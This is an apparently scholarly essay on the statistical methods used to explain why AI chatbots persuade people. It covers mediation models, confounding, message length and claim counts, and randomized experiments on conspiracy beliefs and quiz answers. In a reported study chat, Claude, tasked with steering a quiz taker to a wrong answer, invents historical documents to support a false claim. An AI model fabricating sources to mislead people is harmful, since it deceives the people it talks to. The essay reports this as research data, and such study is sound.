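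The same test could in principle refute the hypothesis that prompts persuade only through the number of claims. It works with mediators that take a limited set of values, so a researcher would probably have to group the counts, say into 0–5, 6–10 and so on. Two conversations in the same group could differ by several claims, and the test might reject the hypothesis for that reason alone. If the test did not reject the hypothesis, that would mean only that the data are compatible with it.

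The defence of mediation analysis is that every way of identifying a mechanism requires assumptions, so researchers should state theirs and test how sensitive their results are to them. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* takes this position, arguing that randomising the treatment cannot identify a mechanism by itself. Montgomery and colleagues warn about mediation analysis but accept it on roughly these terms. The work on shortcuts strengthens the defence, because researchers who avoid the formal method rely on similar assumptions without stating them.

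Stating the assumption of no unmeasured confounding does not make it plausible, and there are specific reasons to doubt it here. Participants influence how many claims they get, and the information prompt calls for better arguments as well as more facts. An indirect effect estimated from ordinary conversations deserves little weight unless the researchers have measured these things, or have at least reported how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn the estimate.

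The other option is to change the number of claims directly, as Bullock, Green and Ha proposed for mediators in general. The intervention must change the number of claims without affecting persuasion in any other way. But an AI told to use fewer facts may also write shorter messages, argue less well or tell more stories.

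## Mediation models fitted to individual conversations

Some researchers have nonetheless looked for the mechanism in ordinary transcripts. They score every conversation on several features, such as evidence, warmth or confident wording, and enter all the scores in one regression as parallel mediators, meaning that each feature has its own route from treatment to outcome. With five features, the outcome equation becomes

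$$Y = \alpha_Y + c'T + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2 + \dots + b_5M_5 + \varepsilon_Y$$

As with a single mediator, the indirect effect through feature $j$ is $a_jb_j$, where $a_j$ is the treatment's effect on that feature. Each $b_j$ comes from comparing conversations with the same treatment and the same scores on the other four features, so it is causal only if the remaining differences in feature $j$ are as good as random.

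### Five persuasion strategies

Costello and colleagues fitted a mediation model to 658 of their conversations about conspiracy theories. In each conversation, the AI had one of four sets of instructions: the standard instructions, instructions to keep replies short, "Just-the-Facts" instructions to inform rather than persuade, or "No Facts" instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

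The features came from an earlier study, for which the researchers had asked GPT-4 Turbo ten times how it would talk someone out of a conspiracy belief and kept the 16 strategies that appeared in at least half of the answers. GPT-4o then rated how heavily the AI used each strategy, from "none" to "high". Because many of the strategies overlap, the researchers reduced the 16 ratings to five components using principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measures with a few weighted combinations. The component they call Facts & Evidence combines presenting contradicting evidence, offering alternative explanations and pointing out logical flaws, so it measures rebuttal in general and not just the use of facts.

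Under the No Facts instructions, the AI scored 2.28 standard deviations (SD) lower on Facts & Evidence than under the standard ones. Among conversations with the same instructions, one SD more of Facts & Evidence went with 4.85 points more belief reduction. The product is the indirect effect:

| Component | No Facts minus standard (SD) | Belief reduction per SD (points) | Indirect effect (points) |
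|---|---|---|---|
| Facts & Evidence | −2.28 | 4.85 | −11.07 |
| Sources & Experts | −0.97 | 3.24 | −3.14 |
| Stories / Metaphors / Examples | +1.30 | −1.09 | −1.42 |
| Harms & Empathy | +0.38 | −0.83 | −0.31 |
| Rapport / Common Ground | +0.16 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Sum | | | −15.96 |

Only the slopes for Facts & Evidence and Sources & Experts differ clearly from zero. The Facts & Evidence path alone is larger than the whole difference between the two sets of instructions. That difference was 7.2 points in the main comparison and 8.1 points in the path model, which omits some conversations. So although the Facts & Evidence path makes up 69 per cent of the sum of the paths, this doesn't mean that evidence explains 69 per cent of the difference.

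This can happen because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Here the indirect effect of the No Facts instructions is −15.96 and the direct effect is +7.86, which gives a total effect of −8.10. Taken literally, this means that a No Facts AI that matched the standard AI on evidence and everything else in the table would have beaten it by nearly 8 points. For this reason, Costello and colleagues warn that the shares are "not proportions mediated".

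The positive direct effect might be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 15.9. It might also be real, if the No Facts AI did something persuasive that none of the five components captures. Confounding could also have made the slope of 4.85 too steep, as in the worked example in the previous section. Or the slope could be right for the small differences between conversations with the same instructions but wrong for a drop of 2.28 SD. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is largely an extrapolation of this kind. The direct effect would vanish if the slopes were about half as steep overall. For the other two sets of instructions, the indirect effect is also negative and the direct effect positive (−1.6 and +1.4 for Just-the-Facts, −2.2 and +5.5 for short replies), although none of these four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

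The model is saturated, so no fit statistic can test it. A path model can fail a test of fit only if it rules something out, for example by leaving out an arrow. This one has 45 free parameters to match 45 variances and covariances in the data, not counting the relationships among the conditions and the starting belief, which it takes as given. It would therefore fit any data perfectly, as would a model with the arrows reversed, in which changes of belief influence how much evidence the AI uses.

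The published figures allow a rough version of the sensitivity analysis from the previous section. The slope for Facts & Evidence is 3.85 times its standard error. With 658 conversations, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between evidence and belief change, after adjusting for everything else in the model. An unmeasured confounder would erase the slope if it accounted for 15 per cent of the remaining variation in both evidence and belief change. A single confounder that strong would be surprising, but several together might have that much effect.

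### Confident words

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a quiz. Participants answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for success, or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a human.

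The treatment in this model is having Claude rather than a person as the persuader. The five mediators are total word count, emotional tone, and the densities of hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "very", and maximizers such as "completely". Only maximizer density had a clearly significant indirect effect, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from making extremely confident claims.

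| Indirect effect in percentage points (95% interval) | Entered alone | Entered with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) | 4.84 (−1.42 to 10.89) |
| Maximizer density | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) | 1.41 (0.72 to 2.69) |

Length may still have mattered. In the joint model, the estimate for word count is more than three times the estimate for maximizers and accounts for about 60 per cent of Claude's total advantage of 7.9 points, but it is much less certain. Claude wrote 622 more words per quiz than the human persuaders did, so any uncertainty about the effect of a single word is multiplied by 622. Claude and the humans differed far less in their use of maximizers, which keeps the interval for that estimate narrow. A mediator on which the groups differ little can therefore reach significance when one on which they differ greatly does not.

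The difference in maximizers was 0.15 per 100 words. Claude wrote about 700 words over the ten questions, so this comes to roughly one extra "absolutely" or "totally" in the whole quiz. One word seems unlikely to account for 1.4 percentage points. Maximizers probably correlate with something else in the text, and Liu and colleagues say that the density may be a proxy for features they did not measure. The list of maximizers contains only eight words and omits "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published example chats.

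A follow-up experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, but had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the two types of question that both experiments included. The five features together seemed to raise compliance by 3.2 points, while the direct effect lowered it by 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's confident style raised compliance but that something else about its messages lowered it. They call these results exploratory. The total effect is also uncertain, since the mediation analysis puts DeepSeek 0.75 points behind the human persuaders, whereas a simple comparison of averages puts it 3.2 points ahead. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so even the total effect may be confounded, and dividing it into direct and indirect effects adds little.

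The maximizer result did not hold for political persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, the AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage. Both findings could be right, because a feature can mediate a difference between persuaders only if they differ on it. The AI was told to be brief and casual in the quiz, whereas in the political conversations it had the information prompt and wrote almost 300 words per message. Still, confident wording can't be a general explanation of why AI persuades if the AI is more persuasive than humans while using less of it.

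### When the participant's reply changes the count

Participants influence how many claims they receive, and how they do so may depend on whether they are being persuaded. Someone who has begun to waver might ask for details and so receive more claims. The number of claims would then be partly an effect of the attitude change it is supposed to explain.

A hypothetical example with two AI messages shows how this affects a regression. Everyone receives the same first message, which contains 4 claims. It makes half of the participants waver and ask questions, so the AI's second message to them contains 6 claims. The others reply "ok" and receive a second message with 2 claims. In this example, the second message has no effect on anyone.

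| | Claims in message 1 | Claims in message 2 | Total claims | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who waver | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who do not | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

A regression of attitude change on total claims gives (8 − 2) / (10 − 6) = 1.5 points per claim, even though the extra claims have no effect. If another prompt added five claims to the average conversation, a researcher who multiplied 5 by 1.5 would attribute 7.5 points of persuasion to those claims.

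Adjusting for the starting attitude does not help, because the two groups may have started with the same attitude and diverged only after the first message. The reply is a post-treatment confounder, so adjusting for it would require a method such as sequential g-estimation, as well as coding every reply for signs of wavering.

The bias can also go the other way. If participants who had changed their minds wrote "fair enough" and received 2 more claims, while unmoved participants objected and received 6, the same regression would give −1.5 points per claim. Both reactions seem natural, and the example chats that Liu and colleagues published show how easily a reply draws out more claims. In one, Claude was trying to convince a quiz taker that Luther was the reformer's first name, and mentioned historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude came up with a monastery register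 and some early letters. Someone who was nearly convinced could have asked that question, but so could someone who had caught Claude out, and the number of claims would be the same either way.

Feedback is a bigger problem when participants decide how long to talk. In the study of expert persuaders, they could end the conversation at any point from the second turn to the tenth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues regressed the final attitude in each conversation on the logarithm of the number of claims and on whether the persuader was an AI. Once the model included the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was less than 1.5 points and not distinguishable from zero. This result would be expected if AI's advantage came from making more claims, but it might also appear if people who were enjoying the conversation, or finding it convincing, stayed longer with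 an AI and so collected more claims.

The result also relies on a long extrapolation. Even after coaching, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, while the AI made about 37, so the result depends on whether the logarithm correctly describes how the value of each additional claim declines.

### What coding the first message repairs

Costello and colleagues avoid most of the feedback problem. GPT-4o rated all three AI messages in each conversation, but the path model uses only the ratings of the first, which the AI wrote before the participant could react to anything it said. Every conversation also had exactly three rounds, so participants could not get more evidence by talking longer.

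The participants still influenced that first message, because the AI had already received a summary of the conspiracy theory they believed, their rating of the belief and their reasons for it in their own words. People with higher starting ratings got first messages with slightly lower scores on Facts & Evidence, by about 0.07 SD for every 10 points. The path model adjusts for the starting rating, but not for the topic or for what the participant wrote.

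How specific a belief is and how true it is could both matter. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave has given the AI a specific claim to refute, and may change their mind once that reason is gone. Someone who believes it only because they don't trust the government has given the AI much less to refute. Specific facts made up 28 per cent of the AI's claims when the belief was too vague to check, and 40 per cent when it was false or mostly false. Some of the beliefs may also have been partly right. The researchers had a web-searching AI judge them, and it classified about 27 per cent of those in this experiment as mixed or plausible. The AI has less good evidence against such a belief, and the participant has less reason to give it up, so the amount of evidence and belief change would be correlated even if the evidence had no effect.

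The quality of the arguments is also unmeasured. GPT-4o rated how extensively a message used contradicting evidence, not how good the evidence was, so two messages rated "high" might differ greatly in how well they answer the participant's actual reason for believing.

Later events could also affect the ratings of the first message, because GPT-4o saw the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, when it rated that message. It was instructed to use the replies only as context, but a reply such as "I didn't know that, good point" may well lead it to give the preceding message a higher score for evidence. The researchers could check this by having GPT-4o rate the first messages again with everything after them removed.

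Coding only the first message also changes what the slope means. An AI that opens with a lot of evidence will probably continue in the same way, so the 4.85 points may reflect all three messages and aren't the effect of one evidence-rich message. If the later messages vary independently of the first, their effects end up in the direct effect or in the unexplained variation. This limitation is reasonable because coding only the first message keeps the participant's reaction out of the mediator.

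### The choice of mediators

A mediation analysis can identify a feature as the mechanism only if that feature was measured. Liu and colleagues counted words and maximizers but not claims, so their analysis could not have shown that claims were responsible. The path model for conspiracy beliefs includes neither the number of claims nor the number of words. When a model omits a feature that matters, that feature's effect appears in the estimates for the included features correlated with it, or in the direct effect if none are.

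The results also depend on what else the model adjusts for. Costello and colleagues fitted a second, more flexible model to 1,174 conversations from all eight conditions of the experiment, without adjusting for condition. In that model, appeals to harm and empathy were associated with less belief reduction, whereas the path model found no detectable association. One likely reason is that the No Facts AI made more appeals to empathy and also persuaded people less, so a model that doesn't adjust for condition attributes part of the difference in persuasion to empathy.

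The researchers ran the principal component analysis twice, on slightly different sets of conversations. Four of the five components had correlations of at least 0.90 between the two versions. The correlation for Stories / Metaphors / Examples was only 0.51, because the version in the path model gives more weight to Socratic questioning. The finding that stories made little difference is therefore partly about Socratic questioning.

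Mediators may also affect one another. If an AI cites an expert to refute a claim, part of the effect of Facts & Evidence goes through Sources & Experts. A parallel model counts that part only towards sources, so the split between 69 per cent for evidence and 20 per cent for sources is somewhat arbitrary. The sum of the two paths does not have this problem, and it is the more useful number because both paths concern evidence.

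The most important choice for the volume hypothesis is whether to rate evidence or count claims, because the two measures are very different. Among conversations with the standard instructions, first messages with more claims scored lower on Facts & Evidence (r = −0.30), perhaps because an AI that develops one rebuttal at length has less room for separate facts. In a separate analysis of 1,963 conversations from their two experiments, Costello and colleagues found no association between the number of specific empirical claims and belief change (−0.003 points per claim, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.09). Belief reduction was associated with the share of claims that consisted of reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true, such as how many people would have had to keep the secret. It was 1.5 points larger for each ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

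In the same transcripts, facts look like the main mechanism when GPT-4o rates how much the AI relied on evidence, but irrelevant when the measure is the number of specific facts. The path model therefore can't support the claim that AI persuades by presenting more facts. The lack of an association with the count isn't strong evidence against that claim either, because the count covers the whole conversation. Participants' replies may have influenced it, and an AI may need to produce more facts for people who are harder to convince.

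## Separating the number of claims from length and quality

Suppose a participant tells a chatbot that facial recognition would do nothing about crime, and the chatbot replies with this invented finding: "In a 2021 trial in three cities, police found wanted suspects twice as fast when they used it." An extractor would count one claim, or perhaps two. But the reply also contains eighteen words, a date, a number and a vague source. It sounds confident and answers the participant's point directly. If the participant then moves the slider, any of these could be the reason.

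Some of these features, such as specificity, are part of any checkable claim, since nobody can check a statement that isn't specific about something. Others only tend to accompany claims, since a chatbot can state a fact hesitantly, leave out the source, or choose a fact unrelated to the person's reasons. Fluency probably varies little between the fact-rich and fact-poor messages of one large model, but a good deal between a large model and a very small one.

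Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques found in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* that an argument can become more persuasive when people see it twice, presumably because it feels familiar. The extractor can count a repeated fact twice, so an effect of familiarity could look like an effect of information.

Argument quality is harder to hold fixed, because researchers don't agree on what it is. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo call an argument strong if it makes people think favourable thoughts. This definition, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines, almost guarantees that strong arguments are persuasive. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken split quality into how desirable a proposal's consequences are and how probable they are. Factual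 claims bear mostly on probability. For example, evidence can show that a policy would cut crime, but it can't show that the reduction is worth the loss of privacy.

### Length as a confounder, a by-product or a cue

Long messages tend to contain more claims than short ones. One possible reason is that a third factor increases both length and the number of claims. For example, a wordy model may give more explanations, examples and facts. If the explanations persuade people, length is a confounder, or at least a proxy for one, and a researcher who ignores it will overestimate how much the facts persuade.

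Adding facts also makes a message longer. If each claim needs about 25 words, ten more claims add about 250 words. Holding length fixed then means comparing a message with twenty claims to one with ten claims and 250 words of other material. The result depends on that material, since facts will look less useful if it is a moving story than if it is padding.

Length might also persuade people directly, as a cue. Readers may assume that anyone with so much to say probably has a good case, without weighing the argument itself. This could happen whether length is a confounder or a by-product.

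Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested the cue idea on 120 psychology students. Each student read an interview with a biology student who gave three reasons for opposing environmental preservation. The reasons were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words on average) or short (about 70 to 80 words). In pretests, students had rated the long and short versions as similarly strong.

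One or two weeks earlier, the participants had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. Among the third who listed least, long messages moved opinions about 1.5 points further than short ones on a 15-point scale, and strong reasons worked no better than weak ones. Among the third who listed most, length made a difference of about 0.1 points, and strong reasons moved opinions about 1.1 points further than weak ones. Participants also rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long.

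These results fit the idea that length works as a cue for people who know little about a topic, but they are not conclusive, because the effect of length did not differ statistically significantly between the three groups. The long versions also contained more detail, though Wood and colleagues describe the information as essentially the same. All versions gave three reasons, but GPT-4o might well have counted more claims in the long ones.

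This table uses invented numbers to show why the choice of comparison matters. Each cell gives attitude change in percentage points, with the number of claims per 1,000 words in brackets.

| | 500 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 claims | 4 (20) | 5 (10) |
| 20 claims | 5 (40) | 7 (20) |

With length fixed at 1,000 words, ten extra claims add 2 points. At 500 words they add only 1, perhaps because the message becomes a bare list. If the message grows as the AI adds facts, from 10 claims in 500 words to 20 in 1,000, the gain is 3 points. All three figures are correct. The first two are the effect of using space for facts instead of something else, which a regression that includes both words and claims tries to estimate. The third is more relevant to a company that wants to know the effect of telling its chatbot to use more facts without limiting message length.

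The 3-point gain occurs with no change in density, the number of claims per word. Doubling density from 10 to 20 claims per 1,000 words raises persuasion by 2 points if the AI adds claims, but lowers it by 1 point if the AI cuts words. The effect of density in this table therefore depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

### Experiments on the number of arguments

Psychologists were already varying the number of arguments in a message in 1974, when Calder, Insko and Yandell did so with a simulated jury trial. In this literature, an argument is a reason with some support. It may contain several factual claims or none, so the results apply only loosely to the number of claims.

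Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed that people examine a message's arguments when the issue matters to them, and otherwise save effort by using simple rules such as agreeing with people they like. Petty and Cacioppo have a similar theory. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), argument quality mattered when the issue was relevant to students, while the speaker's expertise mattered when it wasn't.

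In Chaiken's first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who argued that people should sleep less or that the university should move to three terms a year. He gave either two or six arguments, after either praising or insulting undergraduates. Half the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which was meant to make them take it seriously. Chaiken drew the two arguments at random from the same six, so the two-argument messages should not have been systematically better or worse argued, but they were shorter.

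Averaged over the likable and unlikable speaker, giving six arguments instead of two added about 1.7 points of opinion change among students who expected a discussion and about 0.8 points among the rest. Only the 1.7 was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.24), so the results don't establish that the number of arguments matters only to involved readers. The 1.7 points also came mostly from the unlikable speaker. The extra arguments raised opinion change from 0.48 to 3.28 when the speaker had insulted students, but only from 2.20 to 2.79 when he had praised them.

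Chaiken's second experiment can't answer this question because it changed the number of arguments and the speaker's likability together. In it, 80 students read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. When the change to the university calendar was years away, the likable speaker's single argument moved opinions further (4.68 points against 2.18). When the change was close, the five arguments moved opinions slightly further, but the difference was not statistically significant.

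Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied both the number and the quality of arguments. Wood and colleagues report that people in this research who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. According to the abstract of *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, larger numbers of arguments in earlier work seemed to persuade people with little involvement in the issue, whereas the effect on involved people depended on the quality of the arguments.

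This may be compatible with Chaiken, who found no significant effect of number on uninvolved students, because those students did move further with six arguments, though not by a statistically reliable amount. However, a later study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, raised involvement by letting students vote on the questions in their own final examination, and compared three arguments with nine. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and their number had no significant main effect on any outcome.

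Some evidence also suggests that adding weak arguments to strong ones makes a message less persuasive to readers who care about the issue, though findings are mixed. If this holds for chatbots, some claims weaken a message, and a count that treats every claim as adding the same amount of persuasion is wrong about them.

### Three readings of a claims effect

Suppose an experiment did show that extra claims persuade people, with length and everything else held fixed. The possible reasons mentioned earlier would remain: each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain one claim that fits the person, or the number itself might be a cue. The shape of the relationship won't settle it. If each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being the one that matters to a given person, and the chances are independent, the probability that a message contains at least one such claim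 is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

which is 41 per cent for 5 claims, 65 per cent for 10 and 88 per cent for 20. The curve flattens as the list grows. It would also flatten if each claim added a little but readers got tired, or if twenty facts impressed people only slightly more than fifteen.

Other observations would separate the explanations better:

| If researchers... | Each claim adds a little | One claim fits the person | The number is a cue |
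|---|---|---|---|
| replace good claims with poor ones | the effect shrinks | the effect shrinks | little changes, unless people notice |
| keep only the claim that best answers the person's stated reason | most of the effect disappears | most of it remains | most of it disappears |
| say that there are twenty facts but show three | little of the effect remains | little remains, unless the three happen to fit | much of it remains |
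| compare individual participants | many people move a little | some people move a lot and others not at all | people who know or care little move most |

Comparing individual participants is the weakest test, because attitude ratings are noisy and researchers cannot see how much each person's attitude would have changed without the extra claims. The first three tests change what people read, so researchers can rely mostly on random assignment to estimate the effect.

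The older experiments give each explanation some support, probably for different people. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, students who knew little responded to length, as the cue explanation predicts. In Chaiken's experiment, students who expected a discussion changed their opinions more if they remembered more of the arguments (r = 0.26), while among the others the correlation was only 0.06. This fits the idea that involved people use the content, although agreeing with the arguments could also have made people remember them.

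How long opinion change lasts may also help distinguish the explanations. Uninvolved students who had read the likable speaker's message lost over a third of their opinion change within about ten days, while the change among involved students was fairly stable. This result concerns likability rather than the number of arguments, but if number is the same kind of cue, its effect should fade too.

Participants in the AI experiments write several messages, which suggests more effort than skimming an interview. But researchers assign them political positions that they may never have thought about, and Wood and colleagues would predict that such people are the most open to cues. The type of issue could also matter. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) proposes that more arguments make a practical product seem less risky to buy, but not one that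 people buy for pleasure. Similarly, the number of claims might matter more for a tax rule than for a question of national identity.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Statisticians have studied the general problem of estimating how one feature of a text affects its readers. Researchers usually assign texts to readers at random. Readers of fact-rich and fact-poor texts are then alike on average, but the texts may still differ in length, tone and much else.

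*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which Fong and Grimmer showed 1,886 people up to four biographies each, drawn from 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress. Participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100. A statistical model then found ten features in the texts, such as military experience, and estimated how each was associated with the ratings. These features are called latent treatments because nobody had labelled them in advance. To interpret the estimate for military experience as a causal effect, a researcher must assume that no other feature both accompanies it and affects the ratings. But biographies that mention military experience may also differ in education, family, length and detail.

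In later work, Fong and Grimmer recommended adjusting for other topics in the text, provided that the feature of interest doesn't determine them. Imai and Nakamura object that such topics are hard to identify in practice. Length poses this problem when studying factual claims, because it may partly result from the number of claims.

Egami and colleagues (2022) addressed a different problem, which arises when a researcher uses readers' responses to decide how to code the texts. The coding can pick up chance patterns that the same responses then appear to confirm. Their solution is to develop the coding in one part of the sample and estimate the effect of what it measures in another. This assumes that the coding measures the same thing in both parts, and it leaves less data for the final estimate. Splitting the sample would protect against a researcher rewording the instructions for counting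 claims until the count predicts attitudes, but it would not separate the number of claims from length or quality, because these vary together in both parts.

Imai and Nakamura try to adjust for everything in a text other than the feature being studied, without first listing it. They use texts from an open-weight language model, code each one as having the feature or not, and collect readers' responses. They also use the model's internal representation of each text, which is a list of numbers the model computes while writing (4,096 per text for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). A neural network compresses these numbers into a shorter summary, which they call a deconfounder, that helps predict responses beyond what the feature itself predicts. The analysis then compares texts that have similar summaries but differ in the feature. The method can also be used on texts from other sources,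 because a researcher can have the open model reproduce them word for word.

The method requires the model to always write the same text from the same internal state. Its key assumption is separability, which means that we can change the feature without changing the other features that affect the response. This is plausible for military service, since a biographer can add it without changing the description of the person's education. It is much less plausible for the number of claims, because adding claims changes how specific the text is and usually its length. In Imai and Nakamura's simulations, the method worked well with a separable feature, but every method they tried did badly when the feature and the confounder were overlapping topics.

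In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate texts, adjusting its internal activity to make a chosen feature stronger or weaker. They then compare texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, while controlling for each text's embedding, which is also a list of numbers that summarises the text. But a good embedding captures the feature along with everything else in the text, so controlling for all of it removes the difference they want to study. They therefore residualise the embedding by predicting each number in it from the feature and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

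They prove that the error is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after the adjustment and $L$ is how sensitive responses are to such differences. Nobody can observe $\delta$ directly, and residualising can leave it large. Let $T$ be 1 for fact-rich messages, $X$ the length, and $\Delta$ the difference in average length between the groups. If attitudes follow a linear model, subtracting each group's average length gives a residual $\tilde X$, and

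$$Y = \alpha + \tau T + \beta X + \varepsilon = \alpha' + (\tau+\beta\Delta)T + \beta\tilde X + \varepsilon$$

So the estimated effect of being fact-rich is $\tau+\beta\Delta$, the same as with no adjustment. If fact-rich messages are 400 words longer and every 100 words add 0.5 points, the estimate still includes 2 points that come from length. Feldman and colleagues reduce such differences by deriving both groups from the same original texts. In their simulations, residualising cut the error considerably, but they generated the simulated responses from the residualised embeddings, so differences that residualising had removed could not affect the responses. They have not yet tested the method on human readers.

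Another approach is to have a language model rewrite each text to change only one attribute. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, do this for attributes such as anger, and train a second model on the original texts and responses to predict how people would respond to the rewritten ones. They acknowledge that a rewrite may change more than the intended attribute. Avoiding this would be especially hard when removing half the facts, because the model has to either replace them with something else or shorten the text.

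These methods all assume that readers don't influence which text they get, so none of them accounts for how participants' replies shape a chatbot's later messages. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) faced a milder version of this problem in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where a program chose an argument's content and structure step by step. The program logged every choice, but later choices depended on earlier ones, so the paper reports only associations. The single persuasive messages that some participants read in the 2025 experiments would suit these methods better than the conversations do, but those messages were all about 200 words long, so they could show little about the effect of length.

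### When there is nothing to compare

Any adjustment for length and quality requires overlap, meaning that among messages of the same length and quality, some contain many claims and others few. In the invented table, there would be too little overlap if chatbots hardly ever put 20 claims into 500 words. The data would then consist mainly of short messages with few claims and long messages with many, and no calculation could separate the effect of claims from the effect of length.

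Software will usually produce an estimate anyway. Suppose that of 1,000 messages about 500 words long, only 3 contain 20 claims. A common method weights each message by the inverse of the probability that a message of its length has that many claims, so each of those three would count as about 333 messages. If one of them went to someone who was already about to change their mind, the estimate would jump. A regression would avoid the jump by extending a straight line from messages with other lengths and claim counts, but it would have to assume that the line holds where data are missing.

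Imai and Nakamura's reanalysis of the candidate biographies shows how badly estimates of a single text feature's effect can go wrong. Only 7 per cent of the ratings concerned a candidate with military experience. Their own method estimated that it raised ratings by 4.9 points on the 0–100 scale, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods, which learn a summary of the text that also predicts the feature, gave −4.3 and +45.7 points from the same data. Under those methods, every biography had an estimated probability of mentioning military experience below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, so there were practically no comparable texts with and without it. Researchers could also plot these probabilities for fact-rich and fact-poor messages as a simple check.

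If overlap is poor, a researcher can drop the extreme cases or give more weight to texts that could plausibly have contained either few or many claims. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then applies only to the kinds of message where the number of claims varies. For chatbots, those might be mid-length messages with a moderate number of facts, whereas the volume hypothesis is mostly about very large numbers of facts.

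A bigger sample helps when short, fact-rich messages are rare, but not when they are impossible, as with twenty complete claims in thirty words. Other messages are possible, but a chatbot seldom writes them unless someone tells it to be brief. Researchers can only learn about those by having a chatbot write them and showing them to people.

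## Experiments that forbid or shorten the evidence

Changing a chatbot's instructions is the simplest way to get messages that it would rarely write otherwise. In their experiments on conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue without evidence in one condition and to keep its replies short in another. They assigned participants to conditions at random, so attributing differences in belief change to the instructions does not require the assumptions about confounding that mediation models need. It is harder to tell which part of the changed instructions caused the differences.

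### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment involved 1,290 US adults. In the baseline condition, GPT-4 tried to talk each person out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Five other conditions each changed one feature of the dialogue. The "Just-the-Facts" instructions told the AI to inform without persuading, and the "No Facts" instructions told it to persuade without evidence. In two other conditions the AI's instructions stayed the same, but participants read beforehand either that the AI would try to change their minds or that they were about to debate it.

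| Condition | Participants | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | 26.2 | 10.9 | |
| Just-the-Facts | 127 | 33.2 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | 137 | 17.7 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Persuasive aim disclosed | 132 | 27.0 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Presented as a debate | 131 | 28.0 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
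| No Facts | 129 | 7.1 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The differences come from a model that adjusts for starting belief, and a positive difference means belief fell further than in the baseline. Two other conditions changed only how the researchers worded the belief or when they measured it, and neither differed detectably from the baseline.

No Facts is the only condition that clearly did worse than the baseline. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 per cent ended below it after a baseline dialogue, compared with 5.7 per cent after a No Facts dialogue. The No Facts AI produced about 35 per cent of the baseline effect, although the interval runs from 1 to 72 per cent. The true share may be lower, because this experiment had no control group that talked about something else. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in such a group. Subtracting that from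 both conditions leaves 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the baseline, so the share would be about a quarter.

The gap was wider among the 906 people whose theory a web-searching AI had judged false or mostly false. For them, the baseline dialogue lowered belief by 13.4 points and the No Facts dialogue by 2.9. This makes sense if the evidence is what persuades people, because the AI has more good evidence against a false theory than against a partly true one.

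The other comparisons each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect, so they could have missed smaller differences. For each of these versions, Costello and colleagues put the probability that it kept at least half the effect at 97 per cent or more. The experiment can therefore rule out that the AI's apparent neutrality or persuasive goal accounts for most of the effect, but not that they contribute to it.

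The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether persuasion requires a dialogue. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message written in response to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. Measured against the control group, the single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (58 to 101 per cent). More people dropped out of the dialogue condition (5.1 per cent) than the single-message condition (0.8 per cent). Counting everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded narrows the gap between the two conditions from 2.8 points to 2.2.

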